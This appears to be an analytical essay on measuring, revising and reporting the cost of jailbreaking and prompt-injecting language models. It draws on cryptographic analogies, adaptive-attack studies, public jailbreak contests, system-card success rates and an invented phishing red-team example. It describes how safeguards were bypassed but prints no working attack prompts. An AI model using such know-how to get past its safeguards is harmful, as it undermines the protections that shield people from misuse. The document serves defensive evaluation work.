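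A model's users all share its strengths and weaknesses, so an attacker can't search among them for a weak one, as he could among people with separate keys. But he can look for a weaker model among those from different companies and older versions that are still available. He can also spread the work of finding one jailbreak over everything he wants from that model, as the Logjam attackers could spread one precomputation over many connections that used the same prime.

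Estimating the cost of breaking a deployed model therefore requires testing that model with the safeguards its users get. FAR.AI's estimates describe Grok 4.5 as xAI offered it in July 2026, not what xAI's training method would produce on average. They don't carry over to the next version, which is a new draw even if the developer changes little.

Retraining is a poor substitute for this test even when the developer can afford it. If a developer trained ten copies and found none weak, it could conclude with 95% confidence only that fewer than about 26% of copies are weak. To show with the same confidence that fewer than one in 1,000 are weak, it would need to train about 3,000 copies and find no weak ones. Training even ten copies of a frontier model would be prohibitively expensive.

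Averages over retrained copies are still the right measure for comparing training methods. Suppose a researcher claims that a new method doubles the cost of breaking a model, but has trained only one model with it and one without. The difference could be due to the random seeds. Training several copies with and without the method would show how much the cost varies by chance, and would help other developers who plan to use the method.

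If a developer trains several copies of a model and releases the one that resisted attack best, it should attack that copy again and publish the cost from the second test. The copy may have done best in the first test partly by chance, which is also why a tester should retest the request that looked easiest.

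## Revising an estimate when a better attack appears

A cost estimate goes out of date when someone finds a cheaper attack, even if the developer has changed nothing. The current estimate for a target is the lowest cost among the attacks known so far to work against it:

current estimate on date t = min(cost of every working attack known by date t)

The list of known attacks only grows, so the minimum cost across them can't rise as long as the target, the success rule and the prices stay the same.

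The true minimum C doesn't change when a researcher publishes a better attack. Leurent and Peyrin make this point about SHA-1, a cryptographic function that they broke in a new way in 2020, in *SHA-1 is a Shambles*. The weakness had always been there, and they estimate that an attacker could have exploited it for a few million dollars in 2010, when SHA-1 was still the most widely used function of its kind.

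Published figures do sometimes rise, for reasons that have nothing to do with attackers getting worse:

- The developer patches the target, which makes it a new target with its own series of estimates.
- The tester tightens the success rule, so that fewer answers count.
- An earlier success fails to replicate or turns out to be the judge's mistake, and the tester strikes it from the list.
- Computing or model use becomes more expensive.

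### SHA-1 collisions

SHA-1 turns a file of any length into a 160-bit fingerprint called a hash, which many systems sign in place of the file. A collision is a pair of different files with the same hash, so a signature on one is also valid for the other. Finding a collision by trying files at random takes about 2^80 hash calculations. An attack from 2004 lowered the estimate to about 2^69, but nobody produced a collision until 2017.

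In 2012 Jesse Walker of Intel projected how the dollar cost of finding a SHA-1 collision would fall, and Schneier published the calculation in *When Will We See Collisions for SHA-1?* Walker assumed that the attack would continue to take 2^60 hash calculations and that rented servers would double in power every 18 months at the same rent. On those assumptions, the cost drops to a quarter every three years, from $2.77 million in 2012 to $43,000 in 2021.

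The actual estimates fell faster. In autumn 2015, Stevens, Karpman and Peyrin, in *Freestart collision for full SHA-1*, put the cost at $75,000 to $120,000, according to Security Affairs' *Cost of Breaking SHA-1 decreases due to a new Collision Attack*. Digital Trends reported a figure of $110,000 from the paper on the 2017 collision, and Leurent and Peyrin's figure for 2020 is $11,000. Walker's values for 2017 and 2020 in this table are interpolated:

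| Year | Walker's projection | Later estimate | Computers assumed in the later estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | $700,000 | $75,000–120,000 | Graphics cards rented from Amazon |
| 2017 | $275,000 | $110,000 | Amazon's cloud service |
| 2020 | $69,000 | $11,000 | Gaming graphics cards from a cheaper provider |

Much of the gap in 2015 came from hardware. Walker's calculation covered only ordinary processors, while Stevens and colleagues ran a faster version of the attack on graphics cards, which are much faster for this work. Schneier told Threatpost (*Practical SHA-1 Collision Months, Not Years, Away*) that he had thought his figures were accurate given what he knew in 2012.

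Two comments under his post had already given reasons to revise the estimate. One reader said that a hash calculation takes about 2^8 processor cycles, not the 2^14 that Walker had assumed, which would make the estimate about 64 times too high. Another said that Amazon's cheap servers were roughly ten times weaker than the ones in the calculation, which would make the estimate ten times too low. If both were right, the cost in 2012 was about $430,000 instead of $2.77 million, with no change in the attack or the hardware.

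In 2015, Stevens and colleagues produced a collision in an inner component of SHA-1, using 64 graphics cards for ten days. The result doesn't belong in this series because such a collision is easier to produce than one in the whole function.

### Better algorithms and cheaper hardware

Leurent and Peyrin measure old and new attacks on the same model of graphics card, so none of the reduction in work comes from cheaper hardware. On that card, their improvements cut the work for a collision from 2^64.7 to 2^61.2 hash calculations, or about 11-fold. The dollar estimate also fell tenfold between 2017 and 2020, but the two dollar estimates assume different rented machines, so the similarity between the tenfold and 11-fold reductions is partly a coincidence.

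A change of unit can hide this kind of progress. The attack behind the 2017 collision is equivalent to 2^61 hash calculations on an ordinary processor but 2^64.7 on a graphics card, because a graphics card speeds up plain hashing more than it speeds up the attack. Someone who compared the 2^61 with the 2^61.2 from 2020 would wrongly conclude that the newer attack took slightly more computation.

In consistent units, the work fell 256-fold on ordinary processors (from 2^69 to 2^61) and then 11-fold on graphics cards. If hash calculations were counted the same way in the original estimate of 2^69, better algorithms reduced the work by a factor of about 2,900 in 16 years. The work halved roughly every 17 months, about as fast as Walker expected hardware to improve. A projection based only on cheaper hardware therefore omits an equally large source of progress, better algorithms.

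Leurent and Peyrin went on to carry out a harder attack, a chosen-prefix collision, in which the attacker decides how each of the two files begins. This makes forgery much easier. They give three prices for it:

| Basis | Price |
|---|---|
| First estimate, using Amazon or Google | $160,000 |
| What they paid a cheaper provider | $75,600 |
| Estimate at that provider's later prices | $45,000 |

The researchers rented 900 cards for two months, or 150 card-years, at $42 per card per month, for a total of $75,600. The lower estimate of $45,000 assumes 107 card-years at $35 per card per month. The higher rent raised the cost by a factor of 1.2, and the extra card time raised it by a factor of 1.4. Roughly a quarter of the card time was wasted, partly because the cards sat idle while the researchers prepared the next step by hand.

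The $75,600 is a demonstrated cost, and the $45,000 is a forecast for someone who repeats the work efficiently. Rents for graphics cards also move with the price of cryptocurrency, so the dollar cost of the same attack could rise again. A record should therefore give the 107 card-years as well as the price.

### Quantum computers and RSA-2048

A large enough quantum computer could factor the 2,048-bit numbers behind RSA-2048, a common form of RSA encryption. No such computer exists, so every published figure for the resources needed is an estimate for a hypothetical machine. The main resources are running time and the number of physical qubits, the quantum counterpart of bits. Qubits make frequent errors, so most of them are needed to correct errors in the rest.

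*How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers in 8 hours* (Gidney and Ekerå, 2019) estimated that factoring a 2048-bit RSA integer would take 20 million qubits and 8 hours. *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers with less than a million* (Gidney, 2025) reduced the number of qubits to under one million but raised the time to less than a week. Both papers assume a grid of qubits connected only to their neighbours, an error in one of every 1,000 operations, a cycle time of 1 microsecond and a control system that reacts in 10 microseconds. The reduction in qubits is therefore due entirely to better algorithms and error correction.

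How much the new attack reduces the resources needed depends on the unit. Before rounding, Gidney's figures are about 898,000 qubits and 5 days, or 4.5 million qubit-days, compared with 5.9 million in 2019. So the number of qubits fell more than 20-fold, but qubit-days fell by only a quarter. The rounded figures of a million qubits and a week give 7 million qubit-days, which would be an increase.

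When a cost has two parts like this, a tester should keep every attack that no other known attack beats on both parts, rather than a single running minimum. The 2019 method is still the better choice for someone who has 20 million qubits and little time, but only the 2025 method works on a machine with a million. The same applies to a jailbreak that takes few queries but many hours of expert work.

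An attack can also be important before it is competitive. Gidney built on a 2024 algorithm by Chevignard, Fouque and Schrottenloher, which needed about a sixth as many error-corrected qubits as the 2019 method but roughly 1,000 times as many of the most resource-intensive operations. Gidney called this tradeoff "strikingly inefficient", then cut the number of operations more than 100-fold. Someone who had recorded only the most efficient attack in 2024 would have missed the algorithm that Gidney improved.

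Gidney wrote that he saw no way to reduce the number of qubits by another factor of ten without changing the physical assumptions. The lower estimates since then change those assumptions. *The Pinnacle Architecture* (Webster, Berent and colleagues, 2026) keeps Gidney's error rate and speeds but allows connections between qubits that aren't neighbours. *Shor's algorithm compiled on cat qubits* (Pappalardo, Goudarzi and colleagues, 2026) assumes a different kind of qubit, which is almost free of one of the two main types of error.

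| Estimate | Physical qubits | Time | Million qubit-days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gidney and Ekerå | 20 million | 8 hours | 5.9 |
| Gidney | 0.9 million | 5 days | 4.5 |
| Webster and colleagues | under 0.1 million | about a month | about 3 |
| Pappalardo and colleagues | 0.023 million | 3.14 days | 0.07 |

Only the first two rows assume the same machine. The attack described by Pappalardo and colleagues needs qubits that go about 100 years without the rarer type of error, far longer than anyone has measured. If the qubits went only an hour without that error, the attack would need about 45,000 of them instead of 22,593.

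The estimate from Webster and colleagues assumes that error signals can be processed within a reaction time of 10 microseconds. *Factoring 2048 bit RSA integers with a half-million-qubit modular atomic processor* (2026) puts the time to decode such signals at 30 to 100 milliseconds for this family of error-correcting codes, which is at least 3,000 times longer.

Analysts can sometimes adjust for a difference in assumptions. Gidney and Ekerå compare their work with another 2019 estimate, by Gheorghiu and others, of 170 million qubit-days. Before adjustment, Gidney and Ekerå's estimate is about 29 times lower. But Gheorghiu's team assumed a machine with a cycle five times as fast. At Gidney and Ekerå's cycle time, the Gheorghiu attack would take about 850 million qubit-days, which makes the improvement about 144-fold.

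### Twelve AI defences, tested again

In *The Attacker Moves Second* (October 2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues retested 12 defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. Adaptive attacks raised the success rate from near zero to more than 90% for most of them.

Ehghaghi and colleagues describe two gaps in the first evaluations of defences like these. Some evaluations used a fixed set of attacks that other people had written before the defence existed. Others searched for new attacks, but with little compute and without accounting for how the defence worked. Neither approach tests what an adaptive attacker could do.

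Ehghaghi and colleagues see incomplete cost accounting as the core problem, because success rates ignore differences in cost between queries. That seems only partly right. More careful accounting would have given a more accurate cost for the weak attacks, but the designers also needed better attackers to discover that a stronger attack existed.

The cost of an attack doesn't fall in proportion to the rise in its success rate. If the rate goes from 1% to 90%, the attacker needs one-ninetieth as many attempts per success on average, but each attempt may cost more, and someone has to design the attack.

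The results do show that a first estimate is likely to be too high. When a developer announces a defence, nobody outside has had time to study it, so the first figure comes from attacks designed for something else. Researchers spent 16 years improving their attacks on SHA-1, which stayed the same throughout. An AI developer may replace a model within months, so the published cost of attacking it often comes from the earliest and least reliable estimates.

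### Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, programs that screen a model's inputs and outputs, are a harder case because many people did attack them. *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* (Davies, Giglemiani et al., 2026) describes a week-long public contest in which participants spent about 3,700 hours and held more than 300,000 conversations. Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. Four participants got harmful answers to the eight target questions, and the contest produced one fully universal jailbreak. Davies and colleagues also report that an automated attack produced a universal jailbreak for about $330 in queries against a later deployment, which protected Claude Sonnet 4.5 in November 2025.

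There are several reasons not to treat these figures as a series. Doing so would mean valuing 3,700 hours of work at a hypothetical $100 an hour, or $370,000, and concluding that the cost had fallen more than 1,100-fold.

The contest and the later attack targeted different versions of the classifiers, and the models may also have behaved differently. The cost of attacking one version therefore can't replace the cost of attacking the other in a running minimum.

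The $330 also leaves out months of research, much as UK AISI's expert-hour figures leave out earlier work on public attacks. Three months of one researcher's time, or about 500 hours, would add $50,000 at the same hypothetical rate. The $330 is closer to the marginal cost of using a finished tool. Other attackers wouldn't have to repeat all the research, but they would have some development costs because Davies and colleagues withheld some details.

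The researchers' accounts were also exempt from bans. The attack used about 660,000 queries and triggered many flags, and Davies and colleagues expect that ordinary accounts would probably have been closed. If 1% of the queries were flagged and each flag cost the attacker $4, an invented figure, the flags would add $26,400. With the hypothetical research cost included, the total is about $77,000, and the apparent fall in cost shrinks from 1,100-fold to about fivefold.

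The contest figure is also imprecise because it rests on a single success. If every hour of work had the same chance of producing a universal jailbreak, one success in 3,700 hours would give a 95% confidence interval of about 660 to 146,000 hours for the true average time per success.

The criteria for success are probably the most comparable part. Anthropic confirmed that the automated attack would have met the standard for a universal jailbreak in its bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders for finding weaknesses. To measure how the cost changed, Anthropic could run the finished attack on the contest version, if it kept a copy, or repeat the contest on the newer version.

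### A revision log

A revision log is a dated list of every estimate for a model, including those later replaced. For each entry, the tester should record the target, the attack, the unit prices, the success rule and the date, and attribute any change in the estimate to one of them. If two things changed at once, the tester can add an entry in between, for example by recalculating the old estimate at the new prices before adding the new attack.

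In this invented log, the success rule is the same throughout: two reviewers must agree that an answer is usable.

| | Entry 1 | Entry 2 | Entry 3 | Entry 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Date | 3 March | 10 June | 1 August | 5 October |
| Target | Version 2.1 | Version 2.1 | Version 2.1 | Version 2.2 |
| Cheapest known attack | A | B | B | A |
| Queries per success | 5,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 8,000 |
| Price per query | 2 cents | 2 cents | 1 cent | 1 cent |
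| Cost | $100 | $20 | $10 | $80 |
| Cost at March prices | $100 | $20 | $20 | $160 |
| What changed | First estimate | Attack | Price | Target |

In June someone publishes attack B, and the estimate falls to a fifth of its previous value, or $20 at March prices. In August the provider halves its prices. The attack now costs less, but the model is no easier to break, so the cost at March prices stays at $20. In October the developer releases version 2.2, which stops attack B completely. The tester runs both attacks again and finds that A still works, though it takes more queries than before.

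At constant prices, the model has become 60% more expensive to attack since March. A reader who saw only the first and last costs, $100 and $80, would think it had become 20% cheaper. The log also shows that attack B, while it worked, had reduced the cost to far below $80.

Entry 4 starts a new series and is less reliable than entry 3. People had seven months to attack version 2.1, but attacks A and B both predate version 2.2. The patch seems to have raised the number of queries needed from 1,000 to 8,000, but some of that increase will probably disappear once somebody designs an attack for the new version.

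Suppose that in November the tester decides an expert must also check each answer, and half of the answers that counted as successes fail the check. The cost for version 2.2 doubles to $160, although neither the model nor the attack has changed. If the tester kept the answers from the earlier tests, they can apply the new rule to those and publish a second series of comparable figures. The ranking of the attacks by cost may also change if one produces worse answers than the other.

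If the judge had mistakenly counted attack B's failures as successes, attack A would again be the cheapest known attack on version 2.1. The estimate would be $100 up to the August price cut and $50 after it. The tester should mark entries 2 and 3 as withdrawn and give the reason, but leave them in the log because other people may already have quoted the $20 figure.

The log should also list serious attempts that failed to find a cheaper attack. Otherwise, readers can't tell whether an estimate has stayed the same for a year because skilled people tried and failed to beat it or because nobody tried.

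### When to retest

Many revisions don't need a new test. If the provider changes its prices, the tester only has to recalculate the bill. After correcting the judge or the success rule, the tester has to rescore the stored answers.

When the model, its safeguards or its default settings change, the tester should rerun every attack in the log, including those that failed on the old version, because a change that stops one attack can make another work. Extra safety training of Qwen3 4B, for example, slightly raised the cost of one attack but made the model easier to break with GCG.

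When someone publishes a new attack, the tester should spend time adapting it to the target. Running it exactly as published and reporting that it failed would repeat the mistake that the designers of the 12 defences made. Until the test is done, the tester can note on the old estimate that a newer attack may lower it.

Even if nothing is known to have changed, retesting is worthwhile before an important decision, such as a wider release or a large contract, because attackers learn and their tools improve.

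### When to withdraw a figure

A tester should withdraw a figure if the successful attacks it was based on weren't real, or if it left out a large cost that the attacker can't avoid. If the developer has only taken the model out of service, the figure is still correct for the dates it covers, and the tester need only label it as applying to those dates.

Claims based on failed attacks need more care. Suppose a tester reports spending $14,000 on a random search without breaking a model, and someone then breaks it for $500 by another method. The tester's report is still true. But if the tester also claimed that breaking the model costs at least $14,000, that claim is now false, and the tester should withdraw it rather than just add a lower figure elsewhere.

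The owner of a system often has to act before the estimate reaches a worrying level. NIST deprecated SHA-1 in 2011, seven years after the first theoretical attack, and some software still accepted SHA-1 signatures in 2020. Leurent and Peyrin think SHA-1 should have been replaced much faster. Gidney applies the same reasoning to RSA. Although he doesn't expect a large enough quantum computer by 2030, he supports a draft NIST plan to deprecate vulnerable systems after 2030 and disallow them after 2035, because he prefers "security to not be contingent on progress being slow".

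A developer that runs its own model can respond to a cheaper attack by changing the safeguards, but it can't change copies of a model that people have already downloaded. At constant prices, the estimated cost of breaking those copies can therefore only fall, unless an earlier result proves wrong.

Such a developer needs a margin at release. If better algorithms and cheaper hardware each halve the cost every 18 months, roughly the pace for SHA-1, the cost falls 16-fold in three years. A model that should still cost $10,000 to break after three years would then have to cost $160,000 to break at release. The margin may need to be larger, because attacks on language models are much newer than attacks on hash functions and may improve faster.

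## Writing the report: worst-case and average costs

To choose a sensible safety margin, a developer needs to know whether a cost estimate is a worst case or an average, and what it includes. No existing convention for reporting attacks requires all of this information. Each covers part of the problem, such as repeated attempts, test conditions or the attacker's skill.

### Success after 1, 10 or 100 attempts

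Most developers publish a system card with a major release. The card describes the model's abilities and safety tests, but cards differ widely in how they report attacks. According to VentureBeat, Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4.8 (May 2026) gives the success rate of prompt injection after 1, 10 and 100 attempts on one benchmark, and after 1 and 200 attempts for coding and computer use. OpenAI's card for GPT-5.5 gives a single score, and Google published no prompt injection results for its Gemini 3 models.

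Success rates at several attempt counts show much more about cost than a single rate does. In the following table, the Opus 4.5 figures come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, and the Opus 4.6 figures come from VentureBeat. The last column shows what the rate would be if every attempt had the same chance of success as the first.

| Model | Attempts | Reported success | Success at a constant chance |
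|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| Opus 4.5 | 10 | 33.6% | 38% |
| Opus 4.5 | 100 | 63% | 99% |
| Opus 4.6, operating a graphical interface without safeguards | 1 | 17.8% | 17.8% |
| Opus 4.6, same setting | 200 | 78.6% | almost 100% |

The large gaps after 100 and 200 attempts suggest that some targets are far harder than others. The median target for Opus 4.5 took between 10 and 100 attempts to break. The mean can't be calculated from these results because 37% of the targets had not broken after 100 attempts.

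With safeguards, the attack success rate against Opus 4.6 after 200 attempts was 57.1%. In a restricted coding environment, none of the 200 attempts against the same model succeeded, even without safeguards. An average of the two results would be too low for the first setting and too high for the second.

These rates leave out the cost of each attempt and of developing the attacks. TechFeed reports that Anthropic's newer benchmark uses 1,130 attacks chosen because they work in many situations. Someone had to find those attacks first, so the number of attempts measures only the marginal cost.

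Progress over time is also hard to follow because the benchmark changed. Anthropic adopted the newer one because Claude models had nearly reached the best possible score on the old one, and it now reports attack success within 15 attempts. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) gives 2.0% for Opus 5, 5.5% for Opus 4.8 and 20.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. These figures can be compared with each other, but not with the 33.6% for Opus 4.5 after ten attempts.

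Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* leads with the chance that a single attempt at misuse succeeds, which for GPT-6.2 Astra was 1.4% for chemical misuse and 2.9% for biological misuse. That figure is the least useful one for judging the risk from an attacker who keeps trying, and iAfrica reports that the tracker's results show these safeguards weakening under sustained pressure. MLCommons, an industry group that runs AI benchmarks, reports how far a model's safety score falls under attack. None of the 39 models it tested kept its normal score, but the size of the drop doesn't show how much work the attacks took.

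### Government guidance and product certification

US government testers also repeat their attacks. In January 2025 the US AI Safety Institute, since renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, published results for attacks that hijack AI agents. Repeating each attack 25 times raised the average success rate from 57% to 80%. The centre later helped develop the benchmark on which Anthropic reports how often attacks succeed within 15 attempts.

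The centre is part of NIST. Under NIST's 2026 draft guidance on automated benchmarks, testers should state the purpose of a test, record how they ran it and report the uncertainty in the results. A companion NIST report distinguishes, much as Chouldechova and colleagues do, between a model's score on the questions in a benchmark and its expected score on the wider set they represent. But both documents are about benchmarks in general, and a tester could follow them closely without estimating what an attacker spends.

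STREAM, a reporting standard that McCaslin and colleagues proposed in 2025, covers tests of what a model can do in chemistry and biology. Under STREAM, developers should explain how the test relates to a real threat, how they built and scored it, which model version they used, and how the model's results compare with those of human experts or novices. These details would improve any cost estimate. However, a developer can satisfy STREAM by testing a model with its safeguards off, and the report then contains no attack cost.

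The Common Criteria, an international scheme for certifying the security of products such as smart cards, comes closest to a cost estimate. Evaluators give an attack points for five things:

- the time it takes
- the expertise it requires
- the knowledge of the product's design it requires
- the access to the product it requires
- the equipment it requires

Under the rules for smart cards, evaluators score finding an attack separately from using it and add the two scores. A higher score means a harder attack. Suppose an expert needs just under a month to find an attack, and an untrained person can then use it in under an hour. Counting only time and expertise, finding the attack scores 8 points and using it scores 0. If every use also took an expert just under a month, the total would be 18.

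Separate scores like these would have made AISI's figures of 10 minutes and 7 hours much easier to compare. But a total of 8 points can represent a month of expert work or some other combination of factors, so evaluators should publish the individual scores too. The scheme also assumes that a product doesn't change after certification, whereas an AI developer may change its safeguards the following week.

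### Anthropic's severity scale

In July 2026 Anthropic published a draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, which rates how serious a jailbreak is when it gets a model to help with cyberattacks. The scale has five bands, from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and each band is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. A jailbreak's band depends on its scores on four axes:

| Axis | What raises the score | Nearest cost |
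|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | The output takes attackers further beyond the tools they already have | None |
| Breadth | The same technique works on more kinds of offensive task | None directly, though one technique then serves more targets |
| Ease of weaponization | Someone who knows the technique needs less effort and skill to use it | Marginal cost |
| Discoverability | An attacker can obtain the technique more easily | Development cost |

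The evaluator adds the four scores to get a provisional band. The final band can be higher, for example if the developer has no quick fix, but never lower. A jailbreak with no capability gain goes straight into CJS-0.

Discoverability is an imperfect substitute for development cost because it also depends on who knows about the jailbreak. A technique scores zero if it took months of specialist work or if a trusted person found it and kept it confidential. A technique that is very easy to find gets the full score. It is unclear from the draft which score applies when a trusted person finds an easy technique in ten minutes and tells only Anthropic. The estimated development cost would be ten minutes of work whichever score applied.

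The Frontier Model Forum's framework of November 2026 has four similar components, and its lowest score for ease of discovery is closer to a cost. According to Tom's Hardware, a jailbreak gets that score if finding it takes heavy spending on model use, privileged access or specialised infrastructure. The Forum advises against relying on the framework yet and is taking comments until 21 December. It will also test this first version on different jailbreaks, according to Kumari in *Explained*. 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation* rates jailbreaks from 0 to 10 by how many models they affect, how many subjects they work on and how dangerous the output is, but it doesn't include the attacker's effort.

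A severity band can't be converted into a dollar figure. One jailbreak might cost $50 to find and work on a narrow set of tasks, while another costs $50,000 and works on nearly everything. Because the scores for cost and breadth are added, the two could end up in the same band. A company can reasonably treat them alike when deciding which to fix first, but it needs the dollar costs to know whether a petty thief could afford the attack.

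The band can also change when the cost doesn't. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that got a model to find Log4Shell before anyone else did would have been severe. Today the same jailbreak would be CJS-0, because every security scanner detects the flaw. The jailbreak could have cost an attacker the same amount, say $200, at either date.

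A report should therefore give both figures if it can, and make clear that the band applies to the particular jailbreak and the cost to the whole test.

### A reporting template

The template below is a synthesis of these conventions and of the errors that testers commonly make. No standards body has adopted it.

| Field | What to state | Error it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Target and dates | Model version, safeguards, settings and test dates | Readers apply the figure to a later version |
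| Goals and success rule | The requests, the rule, who judged and how often they err | Readers assume that every success was useful to the attacker |
| Attacker | Access, skill and earlier experience with the target | Readers assume that a stranger could do what an expert did |
| Worst-case cost | The lowest cost found, the request that yielded it and the result of a retest | Readers miss a request that almost anyone could get answered |
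| Fixed-target costs | The median, the cheap and expensive ends, and the share unbroken at the budget | Readers take the average for the cost of the one request they care about |
| Average cost | The figure with its formula | Readers compare averages that testers calculated differently |
| Development cost | Hours, money and any tools that other people built | Readers take the price of using a finished attack for the price of creating it |
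| Marginal cost | Queries, money and time for each further success | Readers assume that the attacker pays the development cost every time |
| Flagged queries | How many there were, and whether the accounts were exempt from bans | Readers mistake an attack that the provider would soon stop for a cheap one |
| Censored runs | How many runs failed, and the budget at which each stopped | Readers see only the successes, which makes a hard target look easy |
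| Intervals | A 95% confidence interval for each main estimate | Readers mistake luck for a difference between models |

A recent test shows how much access can matter. Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026) describes 50 trials in which Claude Opus 5.5 had to plan and carry out cyber operations. With the safeguards for an ordinary account, the model's first prompt triggered a block in every trial. With the safeguards for approved defenders, four trials succeeded, and with those for approved red teams, 34 did. The approved users have permission, so they aren't attackers. But someone who took over a red team's account would face only the red-team safeguards, so a cost measured on an ordinary account would badly mislead that red team.

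Gray Swan's public contest of November 2026 illustrates why the attacker's skill needs its own field. The 4,508 participants sent 5.7 million messages to 26 models and got past the safeguards 157,308 times, an average of once every 36 messages. However, only 1,179 participants had any success, averaging 133 successes each, and the other 74% had none. Some of those may have given up early, but the average of 36 messages is still a poor guide to how many a typical participant would need.

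Timm and colleagues give intervals for the number of jailbreaks they found. If FAR.AI's spending is held fixed, those intervals correspond to about $46 to $74 for the $58 average on Grok 4.5, and about $180 to $440 for the $278 average on Gemini 3.1 Pro. The ranges are far apart, so the difference between the models is unlikely to be luck. Writing the Gemini average as "$278" makes it look much more precise than it is.

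### The template filled in

In a made-up example, a tester attacks Model X with 40 requests for help with phishing. For each request, the tester's tool sends one variation after another until one succeeds or it has sent 200. Each query costs 2 cents.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Target and dates | Model X, version 2.1, with the developer's filters on, temperature 1.0 and reasoning on; 3–7 August 2026 |
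| Goals and success rule | 40 phishing requests, listed in an appendix; two reviewers must agree that the answer is usable as written |
| Attacker | One experienced red-teamer with a paid account, no access to the model's parameters and no earlier work on Model X |
| Worst-case cost | 8 cents with the finished tool, for request 17 (25 successes in 100 new attempts) |
| Fixed-target costs | Median of 60 queries ($1.20); a quarter of requests broke within 20 queries (40 cents), and a quarter were unbroken after 200 ($4) |
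| Average cost | 3,600 queries / 30 successes = 120 queries, or $2.40, per success |
| Development cost | 30 hours of work and $150 in model use, or $3,150 at $100 an hour |
| Marginal cost | $2.40 in model use and about 40 minutes of reading per success |
| Flagged queries | 45 of 3,600; the developer had exempted the account from bans |
| Censored runs | 10 of 40, all stopped at 200 queries |
| 95% intervals | Worst case: 6 to 11 cents. Median: 34 to 130 queries. Average: 69 to 171 queries. Share unbroken: 14% to 40% |

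The 3,600 queries include 1,600 on the requests where the attack succeeded and 2,000 on the ten where it failed. Leaving out the failures would have given an average of 53 queries per successful attack instead of 120.

In the main test, the attack succeeded on request 17 at the second query, which would suggest a worst-case cost of 4 cents. In the retest, it took four queries per success on average, so the better estimate is 8 cents.

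With the 40 requests sorted by the number of queries they took, the interval for the median runs from the 14th value to the 27th. An interval built this way contains the true median about 96% of the time, whatever the shape of the distribution. The interval for the average is based on the variation between requests, because queries on the same request are not independent evidence about other requests.

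The costs of 8 cents, $2.40 and $3,150 are all correct, but they apply to different attackers. Someone who has to build the tool and wants only one answer will pay about $3,150, whichever request they choose. Someone who builds it and collects 1,000 answers to similar requests will pay $5.55 per answer, of which $3.15 is for development and $2.40 is for model use.

Even this leaves out the largest expense, reading the answers to find the usable ones. Reading 120 answers at 20 seconds each takes 40 minutes, which costs about $67 at $100 an hour. An attacker with a reliable automated judge would save most of that.

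Bans would also raise the cost. If each flag cost the attacker $4 in lost accounts, the 45 flags would add $180 to the $72 spent on queries, and the average cost per success would rise from $2.40 to $8.40.

Few readers will study the whole table, so the tester should also write a summary that others can quote safely:

> In August 2026 an experienced red-teamer spent about $3,150 developing an attack on Model X 2.1 and got usable answers to 30 of 40 phishing requests. With the finished tool, the easiest request cost about 8 cents in model use and the median request cost $1.20. The other ten requests remained unanswered after $4 of model use on each. These per-request costs exclude the time spent reading answers, and the account was exempt from bans.

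The summary leads with the development cost and the worst case because they matter most to a developer deciding whether to release the model. The median would be better for comparing Model X with another model, provided the tester used the same requests, budget and amount of development work on both. The worst case depends on a single request, so it's a noisy basis for ranking models.

### Three misleading sentences

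After a failed search, writing "The model costs $14,000 to break" suggests that someone broke the model for that amount, or that nobody could do so for less. It would be more accurate to write: "In July 2026, none of 1,000 random combinations from FAR.AI's toolkit was a universal jailbreak of Claude Fable 5, so, with 95% confidence, at most about 0.3% of the toolkit's combinations would have passed the same test."

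*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* says in its summary that Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro "each broke for under $300". This is closer to the truth, since FAR.AI found working jailbreaks of both models. But a reader could take it to mean that a newcomer with $300 could get help with any of the harms tested. A better version would be: "With FAR.AI's existing toolkit, each universal jailbreak found by random search cost an average of $58 in model use for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. None was universal in biology."

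A success rate of zero is also easy to misread. According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, the attack success rate for Opus 5 in a browser "hit zero percent across 129 test scenarios". By the rule of three, the sentence could read, "No attack succeeded in 129 browser scenarios, so with 95% confidence the same attacks would succeed in fewer than about 2.3% of similar scenarios." This bound assumes the 129 scenarios are typical of the ones that matter.

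### Do a few hours of work deter anyone?

Suppose an expert needs ten hours to find a jailbreak for a weapons project that will take six months of full-time work, or about 1,000 hours. Finding the jailbreak adds 1% to the work. Many people conclude that such safeguards barely inconvenience a serious attacker, and that a report shouldn't present ten hours or $300 as a barrier.

There is some evidence that serious attackers will make the effort to jailbreak models. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite reports that Boko Haram, a Nigerian terrorist group, trains its members in jailbreaking to help with weapons and attacks. They also write that Russian cybercriminals have used jailbreaks.

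The opposing view is that the search hours matter because a search takes many queries, and any of them may alert the developer. If each hour carried a 5% chance that the developer would notice and stop the attacker, a ten-hour search would fail about 40% of the time, even though it takes up only 1% of the project.

The attacker may also have to find more than one jailbreak. If the developer fixed each one after two weeks, the attacker would need about 13 in six months. An expert who needs ten hours to find each one would spend 130 hours, or 13% of the project. A group without an expert might take far longer, and it might not be able to tell correct instructions from convincing mistakes.

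But attackers don't always have to find a jailbreak themselves. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite Anthropic's warning that a researcher without a well-paid way to report a jailbreak might sell it on a black market. The buyer would avoid the hours of searching and most of the risk of detection. An attacker could also use a model with weaker safeguards, if one was capable enough.

The sceptics seem right that a few hours or a few hundred dollars will not alone deter a determined group. Safeguards may still stop such a group if the developer detects its search for an attack and acts on it, so the dispute depends largely on how often that happens. Developers could help settle this by having red-teamers attack through ordinary accounts, without telling the monitoring staff, and publishing how many of them the staff caught.

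A fraudster who expected to earn $5 from each phishing email, by contrast, would lose money on Model X at $5.55 per answer.

### How much detail to publish

A full account of an attack would let other researchers check the cost and let other developers fix the same weakness. It would also let every reader use the attack without having to develop it, so the development cost would no longer protect anyone. On Anthropic's scale, a public technique gets the highest score for discoverability, so publishing a jailbreak can raise its severity.

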